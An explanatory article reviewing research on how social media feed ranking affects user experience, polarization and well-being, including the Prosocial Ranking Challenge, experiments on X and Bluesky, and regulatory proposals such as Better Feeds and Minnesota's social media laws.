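Almost all of the improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and the feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Asking people what they want could make their feed more pleasant but also more likely to confirm what they already believe.

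The ranking based on survey answers had only three possible scores, so many tweets tied, and the original version broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke them in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform could similarly rank mostly by survey answers and use a quality score to order posts the answers don't separate.

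Nobody used the third feed, which was simulated, so the study cannot show whether people would come back to it. Half the tweets in the pool were there because Twitter's ranking had chosen them, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. More importantly for real platforms, the simulated feed used each person's actual answer about each tweet, while a platform would have to predict those answers. If the predictions correlate with real answers at only about 0.2, the benefits would be much smaller.

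### Buttons and settings

People can also tell a platform what they want through its controls, but most do not. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjust their feeds in any way other than following accounts. One platform showed that participation could rise as much as tenfold with techniques such as introducing the controls to new users, prompting people to use them or placing them on every item.

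Low use of a control does not prove that people are happy with the settings they have. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a later court case, compared two ways of letting people hide like counts. When users had to turn hiding on, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when it was the default. The company's choice of default affected how many people hid the counts far more than offering the option did. If the two groups were similar, about a third of users would have kept whichever setting they were given, while the other 65% cared enough to bring the counts back.

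As with surveys, a rarely used button can still improve everyone's feed if a model learns from it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as much as positive ones. But it used signals such as clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, and added the prediction to the ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

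Users can also abuse these buttons. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to help their own accounts or causes. Organized groups can do the same on a larger scale. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give each user a trust score based on past behavior. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its human reviewers see first, so a burst of false reports may waste reviewers' time without automatically demoting a post.

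Some workshop participants hoped that generative AI would make controls more attractive by letting people describe what they want in their own words. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. An AI assistant would also need to know enough about each post to follow the instructions.

Platforms have since added more controls, though many of them involve choosing topics. In June 2026, Instagram extended Your Algorithm, a feature that lets people choose topics they are interested in, to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The feature does not let them ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Instagram was testing shortcuts to it (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). Threads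 and TikTok also offer controls over what people see, and Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, urges musicians to reach more people by teaching fans to use them. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets users choose among different ranking algorithms, including some made by other users.

AI can also help without users having to write instructions. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a language model label posts on X by the values they expressed, such as caring or achievement. In one of two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people adjusted how much weight each value got and watched their own feeds change. On average, about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order as on X, close to the 50% that random shuffling would give. In a blind comparison, participants could tell which feed followed their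 chosen values, but this became harder when they combined several values. The experiments show that such controls can work for people who try them, but they don't show how many users would choose to use them.

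## Can ranking change well-being or polarization, and what does that mean for regulators?

Platforms use user-level surveys to study whether a feed makes someone anxious or hostile to the other political party, because a survey about one video can't show that. User-level surveys may cover a single day, the past week or life in general.

Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking often affect how many people report a specific experience in surveys, such as seeing nudity or being bullied. The changes seldom affect satisfaction with the platform enough for an experiment to detect, and they usually move well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

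### Specific experiences and broad outcomes

Some experiences are easy to change. If a platform gives more weight to its nudity detector, fewer people will see nudity and fewer will report it. Bullying is harder to change because the same message can be a joke from a friend or an attack from a stranger, and automatic detectors often can't tell the two apart. Surveys can capture the difference, and Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across harassment, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, though no less common, than in a holdout group.

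One platform said at the workshop that "a narrow scope works." Companies could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but they found it very difficult to improve general well-being.

For example, in 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between them and a group it had kept off the change for six months. If the two groups were about the same size, a survey that large would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

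Instagram got a similar result when it hid like counts, a change to design rather than ranking. This reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) by 2%, but well-being did not change. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, removed reshared posts and showed people less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

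Small effects also take large experiments to detect. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers need about 800 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but about 12,500 for a difference of 0.05. Only the largest platforms can routinely run tests that size.

### Why small effects do not prove that feeds are harmless

Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof that platforms do no harm. One problem is that publishers adapt to the ranking, which an experiment on a small group of users can't capture. The tests of chronological feeds had the same limitation. Iyer told Hendrix that publishers had complained to Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

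A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change worsens well-being by 0.5 SD for one user in ten and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.05 SD. Diet videos may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such differences are. Several platforms often saw large differences by country, age or how much people used the product, while others thought they were fairly rare.

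Finally, a user who gets a new feed still has friends on the old one, and probably uses other platforms too. If the new feed made people less hostile, and their posts became less hostile as a result, the full effect would appear only when everyone's feed changed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook before a US election. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 SD in one and 0.06 SD in the other. If giving up Facebook for weeks does no more than that, we should not expect much from reordering its posts, and an effect of 0.03 SD would be a substantial share of what is possible.

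### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

When the report came out, Stray was already planning a contest for algorithms that might do better. The results appeared in March 2026 in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. Milli co-wrote the paper and helped build one of the algorithms, Diverse Approval.

The researchers recruited 9,386 American adults who used these sites on a desktop computer. A browser extension sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. About 2,700 people kept their normal feeds. The others had used the new feeds for roughly three to four months by the final survey in January. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

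| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Experience on the platforms (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
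| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the algorithm had no effect. A negative number means an improvement for polarization but a decline for the other two outcomes.

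The polarization score measured how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the other, and how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. On a 100-point scale, the average gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points, from about 40. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year for decades, so the algorithms reversed about two and a half years of growth.

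This effect is detectable but still within the report's bound of 0.05 SD. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Meta experiments of 2020, since an effect this small is easy to miss. The well-being result also fits the report. Its margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which is good evidence against a larger average effect in either direction.

The evidence that polarization fell is not very strong. The margin of error for the combined score runs from almost zero to −0.05 SD, and the 1.5-degree change would not be statistically significant by itself. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which is less desirable than people warming to the other side.

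The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically stronger. Participants reported whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that their algorithms may have removed posts people valued. The most promising algorithm is probably the one that moved toxic posts down and constructive posts up, because it reduced polarization without clearly worsening people's experience. But the study was too small to show that any one algorithm was better than the others.

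The effect on use varied by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. In the browsers the researchers tracked, participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit, so time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The paper's subtitle, which refers to less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", fairly describes the result on X but not on Facebook.

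Diverse Approval was the only algorithm that reduced time on X, by half a minute a day, and it had no clear effect on polarization. It is a weak test of the report's claim about approval from people who usually disagree, because it used GPT-4o-mini's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value. The team did not systematically check those predictions against real people's opinions.

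Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such algorithms for everyone, because they could not change feeds on phones and publishers had no reason to adapt to an experiment. Both points are reasonable, but publishers might also learn to imitate whatever the new algorithms reward. The team may soon find out more. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members are building open-source software that will offer similar feeds on Bluesky.

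### Evidence from X and Bluesky

A shorter experiment on X found a similar effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users for ten days in summer 2024 and changed feeds during the last seven. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

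People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite results make it more likely that the posts caused the change. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer of these posts, but this did not show up in the survey afterwards. The researchers found no clear change in how often people visited or how much they liked and shared.

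Stray and colleagues compare the 2.1 degrees with their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge measured the difference in warmth toward the two parties. That difference had an SD of about 35 degrees in the Challenge, which would make 2.1 degrees equal to 0.06 SD, slightly above the report's bound. The 2.1-degree estimate has a wide margin of error, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and seven days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

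In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative, but Stray and colleagues note that it did not affect hostility between the parties. Meta's null results therefore do not apply to every platform or political attitude.

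William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the extreme users whom engagement ranking tends to promote. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed greatly increased moral outrage and political content compared with the chronological one, especially after the election. Users of the engagement feed also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

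After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is more encouraging than the worse experiences in the Challenge, though Bluesky's users lean left and the trial lasted only two months. The main political finding was about how hostile people thought others were. This belief is easier to change than people's own hostility, because a feed full of arguments is direct, if misleading, evidence of what others think.

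### When hiding toxic posts makes people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Challenge, ran an experiment with 664 people. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They thought this could help or hurt, since toxic posts are unpleasant but also show people what their friends are arguing about.

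It raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the two scales by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so the cause was probably not just seeing fewer posts. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where feeds depend more on topics than on friends.

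The extension's effect of 0.15 SD is three times the report's bound, and even the low end of its margin of error is about 0.05 SD. But the extension removed posts completely, while ranking usually moves them further down. In the Challenge, the algorithm that moved toxic posts down had almost no effect on well-being. The two studies also used different questions, one about symptoms and the other about feeling cheerful, calm and rested. A larger experiment should replicate the finding before platforms rely on it, especially because the effect is bigger than the benefit people got from leaving Facebook.

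Toxic posts can harm people other than the reader, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest putting warnings on such posts so users can decide whether to look, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions.

### What should regulators target?

The 2024 report proposes no legislation, but Iyer and Stray discussed the subject with Hendrix. Iyer, who stressed that not every co-author might agree, urged people to stop debating whether social media as a whole harms well-being or increases polarization. Companies struggle to change even users' satisfaction with their products, so studies of broader outcomes will often find no effect, and people will be tempted to treat that as evidence that social media is safe. Iyer would rather agree on specific things platforms should not encourage, such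 as bullying, harassment and misinformation, and then change the design choices that encourage them.

Stray also wanted researchers to keep studying the broad outcomes. He thought the effects were larger than platforms admit but "perhaps less than the regulators would have you believe".

Iyer's approach is more practical for writing rules, because a regulator can check whether fewer teenagers get unwanted messages. But the experiment on toxic posts shows why Stray's approach is still necessary. The browser extension would have satisfied a rule that required less toxicity, and nobody would have known about the extra anxiety without asking people. It seems sensible to base rules on specific experiences and use broad surveys to look for side effects.

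Iyer, Stray, Allen and Sigerson later helped write *Better Feeds*, a set of detailed proposals that the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, published in March 2025. *Better Feeds* argues against making users choose between today's feeds and chronological ones, and recommends three kinds of change.

First, platforms would publish the data and weights they use in ranking, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they judge the teams that design the feeds. Disclosing how teams are judged matters because a company could publish a respectable formula and still reward staff for raising clicks.

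Second, platforms would offer a choice of ranking systems, including at least one designed for long-term value, and would have to respect users' stated preferences. Minors would get a system designed for long-term value by default. If the platform did not know enough about what has long-term value for minors, it would have to give them a non-personalized feed. Since few people change their settings, the default would probably matter more than the choice.

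Third, platforms would continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. This would address the biggest weakness in the 2024 report, that outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Even a year might be too short to catch a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year test of quality scores. A holdout also can't measure effects on publishers, and an average can hide harm to a few people. For countries outside the US, *Better Feeds* adds a requirement to measure harm to at-risk groups, which would help with the last problem.

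The industry still needs to make much more use of surveys and long-term tests. In *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later review of practice, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the use of surveys in recommendations was "far from pervasive". Most platforms at the 2024 workshop did use them, but these were large companies that had chosen to discuss the subject. The institute also found that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms run no holdout longer than three months. Small platforms have a good reason for this, because they can't spare enough users for a reliable comparison. A law requiring longer holdouts could reasonably exempt them, since the largest companies have enough users and the most influence.

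### What happened in Minnesota

Iyer told Hendrix in 2024 that he was working with Minnesota on legislation based on these design principles. He did not name the bill, but it was very likely Minnesota's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, which became law that year. Under its *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, companies must publicly explain how they assess the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how they limit accounts that interact with others excessively.

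The law took effect on July 1, 2025, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025) reported, and legislators have since amended its transparency section. NetChoice, a technology industry group, sued to block the law. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* reports that the group compares ranking to editorial judgment and says the state can't force companies to disclose how they rank content. The same argument could be used against the disclosures proposed in *Better Feeds*.

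Minnesota has since gone further with two laws. One requires health warnings on social media and has led to a lawsuit, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota's social media health warning law* (2026). The other, described by the Minnesota House, bans infinite scrolling and push notifications on the accounts of children aged 15 or younger and makes the most private settings their default. The second law is closer to what Iyer recommended, because it regulates particular design choices and does not depend on proving that social media as a whole harms well-being.

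None of this amounts to the audited, year-long holdouts that *Better Feeds* proposes, and no law appears to require them yet. A company can explain how it assesses quality without testing whether its users are better off.
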